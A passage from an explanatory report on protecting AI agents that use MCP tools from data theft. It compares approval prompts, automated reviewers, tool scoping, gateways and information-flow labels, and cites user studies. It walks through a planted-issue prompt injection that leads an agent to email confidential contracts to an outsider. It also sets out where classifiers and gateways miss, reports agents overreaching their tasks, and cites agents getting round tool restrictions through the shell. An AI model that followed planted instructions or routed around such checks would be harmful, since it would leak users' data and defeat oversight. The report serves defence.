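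In *Understanding Toxic Flows*, Snyk proposes ranking the flows and acting on the worst. A flow that could send production passwords to any web address deserves attention before one that could send harmless metadata to an internal system. Ranking helps a security team that doesn't have time to address every flow. But Snyk reports no test of whether high-scoring flows are the ones attackers use, and data can still leak through a low-scoring flow.

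Snyk also proposes blocking a dangerous combination of tools while allowing others. In its example, a company stops instructions in public GitHub issues from sending secrets to an outside web address, but the agent can still read issues and make web requests for other purposes. How well this works depends on how the company defines the combination. If it blocks one of the 60 flows in the earlier example by naming three tools, the same planted text could still lead the agent to send the same data through either of the other two outbound tools. The company has to block three flows to separate one untrusted source from one private-data tool, and 15 to separate that source from all private data. A rule based on labels would cover all of these flows, and would also apply to any outbound tool added later. Enforcing such rules takes more than analysing the list of tools, because software has to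 follow data while the agent is running.

The analysis is most informative when a new tool gives an agent its first toxic flow. If an agent already has 60 toxic flows and another outbound tool adds 20, its owner learns little from the new warning. Few people have nearly enough servers to reach those numbers, though. Snyk found 13 or more servers on only the top 1% of the installations it scanned. When the software firm has connected only its tracker and file store, it has no toxic flow, and adding the email server creates the first one. If staff are warned at that point, they can see which server is responsible and still choose a different one, such as an email tool that can write only to addresses already in the client files. That restriction would prevent an outsider who opened an account that morning from receiving the contract, but it would not stop a dishonest client.

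## The case for asking the user before each action

Analysing the connected tools can show that the software firm's agent could leak a contract, but not whether the email it is about to send is the leak. Supporters of approval prompts argue that the user can judge this, because only the user knows what they wanted done. A prompt also works against attacks nobody foresaw. Theft through an agent ends with an outbound call, so a user who refuses that call stops the theft, whether the planted instructions came from a tool description, a support email or a calendar event.

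MCP's designers partly share this view. The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. It uses "SHOULD" for this recommendation and "MUST" for requirements, such as including certain metadata fields in every request. A host that never asks its user for approval therefore doesn't violate the protocol. The specification also leaves the design of any approval prompt to the host's makers.

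### What hosts ask

Most applications that use MCP have no approval step. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* covers 1,723 applications from GitHub, which the researchers classified with a language model and partly checked by hand. Of the 1,714 whose code gave a clear answer, 638 (37.2%) block a tool call until the user approves it. Far more (77.2%) let the user enable or disable servers or tools in advance. The most common arrangement, found in 40.0% of applications, has these controls and a log but no approval step, so the model can call any enabled tool without the user approving the call.

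These figures count applications, not users, and a little under a third of the applications are developer tools or infrastructure. The figures also don't show how many approval steps are switched on. Most of the open-source hosts and development kits that Yao and colleagues checked had no approval steps by default.

The best-known hosts have been more cautious. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) examined Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline, and found that all four asked the user to approve every MCP tool call by default. They also let the user allow all tools, or selected ones, to run automatically. Some hosts have since added an option for a second model to review the agent's calls in place of the user. The table compares the options for the firm's email tool after the staff member has approved one message to Marlow Dental.

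| Setting | Examples | What happens to a later email to a new address |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow once | The 2025 default in the four hosts above | The user gets a new prompt |
| Always allow | Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Cursor | The email goes out without a prompt |
| Full automatic running | Cursor's auto-run, Claude Code's bypass mode, Full Access in OpenAI's coding agent Codex | The email goes out without a prompt |
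| Automated review | Claude Code's Auto Mode, Codex's Auto-review | The email goes out unless the reviewer objects |

Hosts often treat their built-in tools differently from MCP tools. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) compared the built-in file tools of six coding agents. By default, none asked before reading a file in the user's project, and Cursor also didn't ask before reading files elsewhere on the computer. So if the private data is in local files, the user may first be asked for approval only when the agent is about to send the data out.

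### What a prompt leaves out

Each prompt describes one call, but a toxic flow is dangerous because of where the data in that call came from. At the software firm, a host that requires approval for every call would show the staff member three prompts.

| Prompt | What the window shows | What the staff member would need to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the newest issue | The name of the tracker's reading tool | Whether the issue contains instructions to the agent |
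| Read a client file | A client's name | Whether that client reported the fault |
| Send an email | An address and a message | Whether the address came from the client file or from the issue, and whose contract the message quotes |

The first prompt looks the same whether the issue is ordinary or planted. The second names a different client, but the staff member asked the agent to read the issue and may not know who reported the fault. The third offers the best chance of stopping the theft, because an attentive person who saw the whole message would notice a contract and a list of fees in what should be a short confirmation. However, the window has to show the whole message, and Cursor's did not in the WhatsApp attack.

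An attacker could instead ask for only one detail, such as the other client's renewal price, in an otherwise normal reply. The staff member would have to notice that the price belongs to another client and that the address is not in the client files. The host has the text of the issue and the file, so it could show where the address came from, but an approval prompt that lists only the call's arguments doesn't. Each request in the weather-and-bank demonstration also came with a plausible reason.

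Even when an approval prompt shows the full call, the user may not be able to tell what the call will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks to build a software project containing a malicious component. The prompt shows an ordinary build command, but when the command runs, the component reads the user's private login key and changes the computer's settings.

Refusing a call doesn't always keep an agent from a file either, because the agent may have another way to reach it. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 77 of them, agents could get around restrictions on their built-in tools by using the shell, which runs typed commands. For example, an agent that could not read a file with the built-in tool could print its contents with a command.

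### What "always allow" permits later

The staff member confirms fault reports several times a day. On Monday, after approving a harmless message to Marlow Dental, they choose "always allow" for the email tool. They probably mean to let the agent send confirmations to clients, but the host records only that the agent may use the email tool.

On Thursday the planted issue arrives. The agent reads it, reads another client's file, and emails the contract to the outsider. The host allows the email because the staff member approved the same tool on Monday. If the staff member has also allowed the two reading tools, which look harmless because they change nothing, the theft happens without the host asking for approval.

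Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, trace the problem to permissions that cover a tool regardless of its arguments. They found that Claude Code and Cursor set fairly detailed limits on their built-in abilities but offered only a choice between "once" and "always" for the same abilities when an MCP server provided them. Claude Code lets users restrict a permission to one project, but this controls only when the permission applies. A file-search tool that the user has allowed in the sales project can still search the whole home directory while the agent works on that project.

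Li and colleagues point out that MCP has no way to limit an approval to particular arguments or withdraw it later. Developers who want these features have to build them into the host.

### How people answer prompts

Consent fatigue happens when people pay less attention to permission requests because they have to answer too many. Before their main experiment, Li and colleagues asked 16 users of AI agents about their habits. Only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" simply to dismiss them. The sample was small and the answers were self-reported. In the experiment, participants chose "always allow" for only 13.3% of their decisions with ordinary prompts, so many users may have the habit without acting on it every time.

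A larger survey had milder results. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| Answer | Share of the 107 |
| --- | --- |
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
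| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Are more willing to allow read-only access | 98.1% |

The respondents were volunteers, many from the researchers' contacts and online forums, and people tend to overstate their own care. The last two rows matter most for toxic flows. Being stricter about writing than reading makes sense for preventing damage to files, but data theft begins with reading. By the time the agent asks to send private data, the user may already have approved access to it, and the request may look like the last step of the task.

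Several interviewees blamed the number of prompts. One said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster, and another approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn host makers against taking repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants. A host that learned from the staff member's clicks might treat those clicks as permission for the agent to email anyone.

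Anthropic has the most data on how users actually behave. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That doesn't prove users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. But 62% of users have switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

The company also ran a controlled test with 1,053 professional testers, who believed they had been hired for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result,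 because it was about to replace these prompts with automated review. On the other hand, the danger was visible in the command, and an email containing one client's price would probably be harder to catch.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people do better if they set rules in advance. In August 2026, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven were overreach, actions beyond the assistant's task such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

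One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that a model had declined to approve, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| Group | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the user was asked |
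| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked about every action (34 people) | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Asked when a model referred the action (44 people) | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Set their own rules (35 people) | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The group that chose its own rules blocked the least. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions waited until the assistant was about to act. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead. Users approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically. Every attempt to access private information was overreach, so choosing "never" for it would have blocked all of those attempts without hindering the task, but only 10 of the 35 people did.

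Yan's results also partly support prompts, since asking about every action blocked the most overreach, at least in a session of about 11 minutes with 18 prompts. Some approvals of overreach may not have been mistakes. Calling the airport to confirm a flight counted as overreach, but more than 80% of those asked in each group allowed it, perhaps because they found it useful.

The study's design also limits what the comparison can show. Participants had no real money or messages at stake, the assistant overreached without any prompting from an attacker, and the three arrangements differed in several ways. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the first and third groups remained statistically significant. Participants in all three groups reported feeling a similarly high degree of control, so a user's confidence in a permission system is poor evidence that it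 protects them.

### Permissions with a stated boundary

Li and colleagues kept the permission prompts but changed what an approval covers. Their software, ConLeash, sits between the host and its servers and handles each call in four steps.

1. It reduces the call to four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading, writing or deleting.
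2. It checks the call against any prohibitions the user has written in ordinary language, such as never sending files from outside a project folder to external recipients. A prohibition overrides every permission.
3. It compares the call with the permissions the user has already given, and lets the call through if one of them covers it.
4. Otherwise it asks the user and offers several scopes, such as this file, this folder or the whole disk. It saves the answer as a permission for later calls.

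The comparison in step 3 has an exact definition. Write a call as φ = ⟨lᵢ, lₒ, τ, E⟩, where lᵢ is the source of the data, lₒ its destination, τ its sensitivity and E the set of effects. A permission φ′ has the same four parts, and it covers the call only if every part of the call falls within the matching part of the permission:

φ ⊑ φ′ if and only if lᵢ ⊑ lᵢ′, lₒ ⊑ lₒ′, τ ⊑ τ′ and E ⊑ E′.

A permission to read one folder therefore covers reading a file inside it, but not reading the home directory or deleting the file. ConLeash can also limit a permission to a particular resource, such as one email recipient. If the staff member at the software firm allowed further emails to Marlow Dental's address, the next confirmation sent there would go through without a prompt, but Thursday's email to the outsider would trigger one. That prompt would be easier to notice because the user would see fewer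 of them.

The method works best when the agent often writes to the same recipients. If most fault reports come from clients the agent has not written to before, most emails will still trigger a prompt, and the staff member may get tired of the prompts and allow any outside address. The agent could then send data to the outsider without asking.

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of calls, which a language model had generated from the tools of 13 real servers. Some sequences stayed within earlier permissions and others went beyond them. ConLeash made the right decision on 98.2% of the calls and flagged every call that exceeded an earlier permission. It handled every call correctly in 96.1% of the sequences that used one server, but in only 82.6% of the longer sequences that used several. Some of these errors were unnecessary prompts, which are safer than missed violations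 but add to consent fatigue.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. Of the 1,435 tool calls in these sessions, 291 went beyond what the user had previously allowed. ConLeash detected 278 of them, Claude Code's Auto Mode detected six, and a standing "always allow" detected none. This comparison favours ConLeash, because the researchers used its own definition of a boundary to decide which calls counted. Many of the 291 calls may have been harmless. The researchers acknowledge that Auto Mode is instead meant to stop actions that are dangerous in themselves.

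The 16 participants chose "always allow" for 46.3% of their decisions when that option had a stated boundary, compared with 13.3% for the ordinary version. Fifteen of them preferred ConLeash. Participants wrote 48 prohibitions, and ConLeash enforced 45. The other three were too vague to translate, such as a request not to touch the user's photos.

ConLeash has weaknesses that matter for chains between servers. It uses a language model to work out a call's four properties, so a wrong classification can lead to a missed prompt. This step also took 4.69 seconds per call in the tests. Li and colleagues assumed that servers are not malicious, so the tests don't show how well ConLeash would protect against a server like the one that offered a fact of the day and redirected WhatsApp messages.

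### Automated review in place of the user

Anthropic responded to consent fatigue with Auto Mode, which does not ask the user about most actions. It introduced Auto Mode as a preview in March 2026 and released it to all Claude Code users in July (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August, Auto Mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans. In October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most other Claude apps too.

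Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two components. One scans tool output and adds a warning to the agent's context if the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. The other, a classifier, judges the agent's calls before they run. Some calls skip the classifier, including Claude Code's own file reads and edits inside the project, but calls to MCP tools normally go through it. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt, then reconsiders at greater length any call it would block. If it blocks three calls in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to step in.

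Anthropic has published these error rates. The first three rows are from the engineering article, and the last two from the August announcement.

| Test | Cases | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
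| The dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% missed |
| Artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research | Not given | 7% missed, down from 12% before improvements |

The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents only about nine misses, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic concedes that Auto Mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

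Few people review every action carefully, and the test with paid testers suggests that this makes approval prompts much less effective. The classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier missed. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so also asking a typical user would have added almost nothing for commands of this kind.

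Evidence from real-world use supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in Auto Mode contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. People may choose different modes for different work, so the mode may not be the cause of this difference.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks that use planted instructions, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in Auto Mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against the latest models without it, so the test reveals little about how much protection Auto Mode adds. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex are more informative about automated review. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automated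 reviewer, a reduction of more than two-thirds. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

Automated review does not solve the problem of tracing where data came from. Auto Mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but Anthropic deliberately withholds what the tools returned so that planted text cannot influence the classifier. Anthropic accepts that the classifier therefore cannot be used to trace a value to its source, but argues that this rarely matters, since sending passwords to an outside address is wrong whatever prompted it.

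The limit on what the classifier can read does matter at the software firm, because the agent's job includes emailing contract details to outside addresses. The classifier would get the staff member's request to email the client who reported the fault, then a call that looks up a client and another that sends that client's terms to an address. It might still block the email because of the fees in it. But it could not check which client had reported the fault, or whether the address came from the client file, because both facts are in text it cannot read. If Anthropic let it read that text, the outsider could address instructions to the classifier as well.

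## The case for limiting which tools an agent can reach

Approval prompts and automated reviewers stop a theft only if the user or the reviewer recognises it as it happens. Many security teams would rather remove one of Willison's three conditions before the task starts. If the software firm's agent cannot send anything out while it reads issues and client files, the contract stays inside the firm even if a planted issue completely misleads the model and the user doesn't notice.

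Limiting an agent's tools prevents it from doing some of its work. An administrator can keep this loss small with per-task scoping, which gives the agent only the tools the current task needs instead of one fixed set for everybody.

### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025, Meta turned Willison's test into a design rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

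- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with an empty context, Meta wants at least some supervision, such as human approval.

Properties B and C of Meta's rule are broader than Willison's conditions, so the rule would have covered the Bankrbot theft, since a wallet is a sensitive system and a transfer changes state.

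The rule doesn't always require removing a tool. Meta describes an email assistant that could comply by reading messages only from trusted senders (BC), by working without any sensitive data (AC), or by writing only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft (AB). The first option fails if a trusted colleague forwards a stranger's message. The human check in the third option has the weaknesses of any approval prompt, and Meta acknowledges that the rule can fail when users blindly confirm a warning.

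An agent can also change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, it starts with internet access and no private data, then gains access to internal systems and loses the ability to communicate. Meta doesn't give the details, but the software firm could apply the same idea. The agent would start with all three servers. Once it had read both an issue and a client file, in either order, the host would withdraw the email tool until a new session began.

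### Three profiles for the software firm

The firm could instead divide the work into three fixed profiles, each missing one condition.

| Profile | Tools | Missing condition | Work it allows | Work it loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledge | Read issues, send email | Private data | Thank a person who left an address in the issue | Quote the reply time in the contract, or look up a contact |
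| Investigate | Read issues, read client files | Way out | Match an issue to a client, show the support terms, draft a reply | Send the reply |
| Write to client | Read client files, send email | Untrusted text | Send support terms to a client the staff member names | Read the issue |

The original request now takes two sessions. Under "Investigate", the agent reports that Marlow Dental filed the issue and is entitled to a reply within one working day. The staff member then opens "Write to client" and types the client's name. The agent looks up the address and terms again and sends the confirmation. The extra step is a small inconvenience for a few reports a day, but it means an agent can't confirm reports overnight with nobody present.

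The separation depends on the staff member carrying little from one session to the other. Someone who pastes the issue, or the agent's summary of it, into the second session may also paste in the planted instructions. The "Investigate" agent could also draft a message containing another client's fees, and the staff member could send it without reading it properly. A host that keeps text from earlier sessions could also undo the separation.

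Each profile has to list individual tools, not just servers. If the tracker's server can also post public comments, an agent using the "Investigate" profile can still send data out. Errico and colleagues counted more than 90 tools in GitHub's official server, including some that delete files, and noted that most hosts gave users no easy way to enable only a safe subset. Each profile also has to account for the host's own web access. The label on the file store needs checking too, because a contract drafted by a client is text from outside the firm.

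### Why the tools have to be chosen first

Starting an agent with few tools does little to prevent leaks if it can request more as it works. Suppose it begins with only the tracker. An attacker can write in the planted issue that the firm's procedure calls for the file store and email, and the model will have read this when it requests more tools. The system therefore has to choose the tools based on the user's request and the list of available tools, before any outside text arrives.

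*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) describes a system built on this principle. A language model reads the request and the tool list, then writes a plan listing the tools the task needs, the arguments the request already determines, and sometimes the required order of the calls. Ordinary code compares every later call with the plan. In one test case, a user asks for the names and email addresses of the other people invited to a networking event. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains an instruction to send an email, but the email tool isn't in the plan, so the code blocks that call and allows the lookups.

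Shavit assumes that the tool list is trustworthy. If it isn't, an attacker can use the tool descriptions to influence which tools are chosen. *Les Dissonances* (2025) tested a filter that uses a model to keep only the necessary tools. It was the most effective defence in the tests, although it once removed a search engine that the agent needed to find stock prices. But when the researchers reworded the malicious tools' descriptions to present them as necessary, the attacks succeeded about as often as without the filter. Choosing tools early protects against the planted issue, but not against a poisoned description that nobody has reviewed.

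There can also be more than one way to limit an agent to the tools it needs. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, more than one minimal set of permissions was sufficient, and the alternatives always authorised different operations. The figure for Google's tasks was 3.2%. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permissions. That person could then choose a set that leaves out an outbound tool, if such a set exists.

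An agent may also choose a more powerful tool than it needs. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that giving the model information about each tool's power often only delayed its use of a needlessly powerful one, particularly after another tool had failed. An explicit instruction to use the least privilege helped more when combined with this information.

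### Attack success and completed work

A defence that blocks every tool call would score perfectly on security, so researchers also measure how many tasks the agent still completes. Many use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, team chat, travel and banking, with instructions planted in the data. Shavit recalculated the benchmark's published results for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on 76 of the tasks.

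| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.7% | 67.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 25.4% | 82.9% |
| Classifier that looks for planted instructions | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Tool filter, applied before the task | 6.5% | 69.7% |

The tool filter stopped most attacks without measurably changing how many tasks were completed, since the small rise is within the margin of error. Shavit's own plans included about four tools on average, from lists of 11 to 28, but at least 15% of tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out. These plans were tested on recorded runs, in which a blocked agent can't look for another solution, so the results probably overstate both the protection and the lost work.

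Shavit then exempted the 44 of 69 tools that only read the user's own data. With a simple list of permitted tools, this cut the share of ordinary tasks that ran into a block from 16.2% to 8.8% without letting more attacks reach their harmful step. In the strictest version of the system, also exempting web page requests raised attack success from 2.0% to 5.8%, because a web address can carry data out. An administrator who can restrict only a few tools therefore has good reason to start with those that can send data out.

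AgentDojo suits this kind of defence, however, because its tasks are predictable. A request to pay a particular bill obviously needs one tool to read the file and another to send money. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. It introduced 60 tasks that all require such a change, with about 33 tools available and seven steps per task on average. On these tasks, the tool filter severely reduced how much work GPT-4o completed.

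They also report a sharp drop for Progent, a system that sets permissions for individual tool calls, and blame the difficulty of writing accurate permissions for so many tools. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), Progent did much better on AgentDojo with hand-written permissions. No attack succeeded, and the agent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks while under attack. A second permission system performed almost the same. Permissions seem to work well when a person knows the tasks in advance, as at the software firm, and poorly for an assistant that has to handle anything.

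The benefit also depends on how often the model would have obeyed the attacker. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested a list of permitted calls with two live models. The list reduced the attackers' success rate by only about four percentage points. Without any attack, it lowered one model's task completion rate by 13 points, with an uncertainty range from no loss to 25 points. This drawback stays the same as models get better at resisting planted instructions, so restrictions that were worthwhile for GPT-4o may be harder to justify for a newer model.

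None of these systems would help much with the firm's original request, because a correct plan would include all three tools, and the planted issue needs only those three. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns a company's written policies into checks on tool calls, shows how much this overlap matters. In simulated airline customer service, where the violations were the agent's own mistakes, its checks reduced the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% without reducing the number of completed tasks. On AgentDojo, where legitimate work can have the same structure as the attack, the checks reduced task completion by as much as 76 percentage points.

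### How a gateway enforces the limits

A company with hundreds of employees can't rely on each of them to configure their own host. It can instead connect the hosts to a gateway, a proxy that stands between them and the servers. Errico and colleagues describe this design in the most detail, though one of them works for MintMCP, which sells one.

1. **Inventory.** An administrator lists the approved servers and their versions, and decides which tools belong to each profile.
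2. **Login.** The staff member signs in to the gateway with a personal account. If everyone shared one access token, the logs couldn't show who did what. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that a valid credential does not establish which specific actions are authorised, so the later steps are still necessary.
3. **Filtering.** The host asks for the available tools. The gateway collects the servers' lists and returns only the tools in the current profile. The model never sees the descriptions of the others, so poisoned text in those descriptions can't reach it.
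4. **Checking calls.** The gateway checks every call against the profile, because a host may have kept an old tool list. If a tool isn't permitted, the agent gets a message that it is unavailable, and an administrator can review the request. The gateway can also check arguments, for example by limiting email to certain recipients.
5. **Logging.** The gateway records the user, the time, the tool, its arguments and the server's response. It has the user's original request only if the host supplies it.

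A tool's arguments are easier to check when the tool does one specific thing. Errico and colleagues contrast a database tool that runs any query with one that returns the revenue for a given month. A gateway can easily check a month, but to check a free-form query it has to work out what the query would do.

The checks take very little time. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, an entire tool call took 0.39 milliseconds both with and without the permission list, compared with 4.6 seconds for a typical request to the model. Those tests used simulated services, and a real gateway adds a trip across the network. The more serious operational problem is that every agent in the company depends on the gateway. If it fails, the company must choose between stopping all tool use and letting calls through unchecked.

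### Four ways to identify an approved server

A list of approved servers, or allowlist, has to identify each server somehow, and the method determines what can change without anyone approving it.

| The rule checks | It approves | What can change unnoticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Any server configured under that name | The publisher, the code and the address |
| Network address | The remote server at that address | The code behind the address |
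| Launch command | A local server started in exactly that way | The code that the command downloads, unless it specifies a version |
| File hash | Exactly those files | Nothing in the files, but each update needs approval |

Names are the weakest of these. The NSA warns that attackers have used similar names to get their own tools loaded in place of legitimate ones. Errico and colleagues found two unofficial Slack servers with official-looking package names at a time when Slack had no official server.

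An address rule would have required new approval for each of the 370 servers in Kraishan's census that moved to a different host. A rule based on the launch command would have failed against postmark-mcp for users who always ran the latest version, which Errico and colleagues describe as common practice, because the command stayed the same while the package changed. A hash would have caught the change if it covered the package itself, not just the general-purpose program that runs it.

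An administrator can combine an exact command, a fixed version and a hash of the package for a local server, but must rely on the address and the operator's reputation for a remote one.

Like any review that checks servers one at a time, all four methods would approve the firm's tracker, file store and email server, and so permit the theft. A gateway can improve on a plain allowlist by not offering all three in the same profile, but only if someone has written that rule.

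### What the July 2026 revision changed

The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 made gateways easier to build. Every request to a remote server must now state in its headers what kind of request it is and which tool it calls. According to Model Context Protocol, gateways can use these headers to direct and authorise requests, whereas previously they had to open the message itself. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* says operators can now use ordinary web tools to apply different rules to different kinds of request. According to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How AgentCore Gateway supports the MCP 2026-07-28 spec*, the new version is supported by Amazon's AgentCore Gateway, which puts many tools and servers behind a single address.

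A gateway can enforce a profile using only a tool's name, but the name does not show who will receive an email. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also lists an optional feature that copies chosen arguments into headers. The email server's developers could use it to put the recipient's address in a header, where a gateway could check it without reading the message.

Removing sessions from the protocol made per-task limits harder in one respect. A server's tool list no longer varies between connections, so a gateway needs another way to tell the firm's profiles apart, such as a separate address for each. Meta's rule applies "within a session", meaning a period with one continuous context. The protocol has no marker for such a period, so the host has to track it or inform the gateway.

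Hosts may also store tool lists for a time set by the server, and each list now indicates whether a shared cache may store it. A gateway that gives different users different lists should mark them private, or one user could receive another's list.

The revision also requires a host to tie its credentials to the login service that issued them and forbids reusing them with another. This makes credentials harder to steal, but the attack using the planted issue doesn't need stolen credentials.

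Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the handles that replaced sessions create a new danger. A handle is text in the conversation, so an attacker might use a planted instruction to obtain one or substitute another. The title's claim is true only of servers that accept a handle as proof of who is calling. A server that checks on every request whether the handle belongs to the logged-in user would reject a stolen one. More broadly, Kale recommends inspecting every call, since there is no longer a session to approve at the start.

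Nothing in the list of changes restricts which tools a host may combine.

### What the NSA recommends

The NSA published its guidance in May 2026, two months before the revision, so its advice on protecting sessions is partly out of date, but its advice on separating tools is still current. The agency suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, so that tools for public data, such as weather reports, stay apart from tools that can reach health records or government secrets. At the firm, this would put the tracker and the file store in different groups. The separation helps only if no agent can use both groups at once, which would break up the original task as the profiles would.

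The guidance also recommends a proxy that limits outgoing connections to specific addresses and methods. This would block a web request to an attacker's site, but not the firm's email theft or the leak through Slack's link previews, because in both cases the servers contact only their usual services.

For monitoring, the NSA wants organisations to log every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, keep an inventory of all agents and tools, and scan their networks for unauthorised servers. It calls gateways that inspect MCP traffic limited and still maturing, and says they may offer partial protection.

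The NSA prefers a local server for private data, to reduce the risk of leaks. Errico and colleagues seem to disagree. They would ban servers on employees' computers unless explicitly approved, because such servers usually run with the employee's full permissions. An organisation can follow both recommendations by running the servers on machines it controls but employees don't use directly.

### What a gateway cannot see

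A gateway handles responses as well as calls, so it can check more information than an approval prompt shows. At the firm, it could detect that the recipient's address appeared in the issue but not in any client file. It could also scan outgoing messages for sensitive data, as Errico and colleagues recommend. These scanners are good at finding data with a recognisable format, like access keys and card numbers, but they may miss a client's renewal price, which looks like any other price, or text the model has reworded or encoded. The gateway often can't determine from the call alone which server a piece of text came from.

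A gateway also misses everything that doesn't pass through it. A host starts many local servers as programs on the same computer and exchanges messages with them without using the network. An employee who adds such a server to the host's configuration bypasses the gateway. The NSA's network scans may not find the server either, because it doesn't have to accept network connections. Errico and colleagues' claim that users cannot bypass a gateway's controls is true only if the company also prevents employees from changing the host's configuration.

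The host's built-in tools also bypass the gateway. In Zenity's Jira attack, a gateway could have hidden the Jira server's comment tool and still missed a web request made by Cursor itself.

Calls to local servers, built-in tools and remote servers all pass through the host. In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) describe the host as the last point where software can intervene before a tool runs. They compared existing defences with the places where attacks could be stopped, and found that most defences concentrated on the tools and that hosts were among the places lacking protection. A company that relies on a gateway therefore also needs hosts that let an administrator switch off built-in tools and block unapproved local servers.

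## The case for enforcing rules on where data may go

Splitting the software firm's task into two sessions stops the theft, but the agent can no longer confirm fault reports by itself. Supporters of information-flow control would keep the task in one session, with the agent connected to the tracker, the file store and email. The host would record where each piece of data came from, and before each tool call, ordinary code outside the model would decide whether the data may go to that destination.

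The legitimate confirmation and the theft use the same tools, so the rule has to depend on whose contract goes to which address. The checking code compares labels and never interprets the text of the issue, so an outsider can't use that text to influence the check. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* advises designers to assume that anything an agent can do for its user can also happen through a model's mistake or a planted instruction.

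### Two labels and how they combine

Dorothy Denning described the mathematics of the method in 1976, long before language models. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents by attaching two labels to each piece of data:

- a trust label, which is "untrusted" if an outsider could have influenced the data;
- a secrecy label, which in its simplest form is "public" or "secret", and in a more useful form lists the people who may read the data.

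Combined data takes the stricter label of each kind. One untrusted ingredient makes the result untrusted, and only people who may read every ingredient may read the result. With t for the trust label and R for the set of permitted readers, the rule is:

(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (t₁ ⊔ t₂, R₁ ∩ R₂), where trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted.

If Ann, Ben and Carol may read one document, and Ben, Carol and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Carol may read a summary of both. A model can use anything in its context in whatever it writes next, so in the basic version of these rules the host keeps one label recording who may read the whole context, and applies it to every tool call the model makes.

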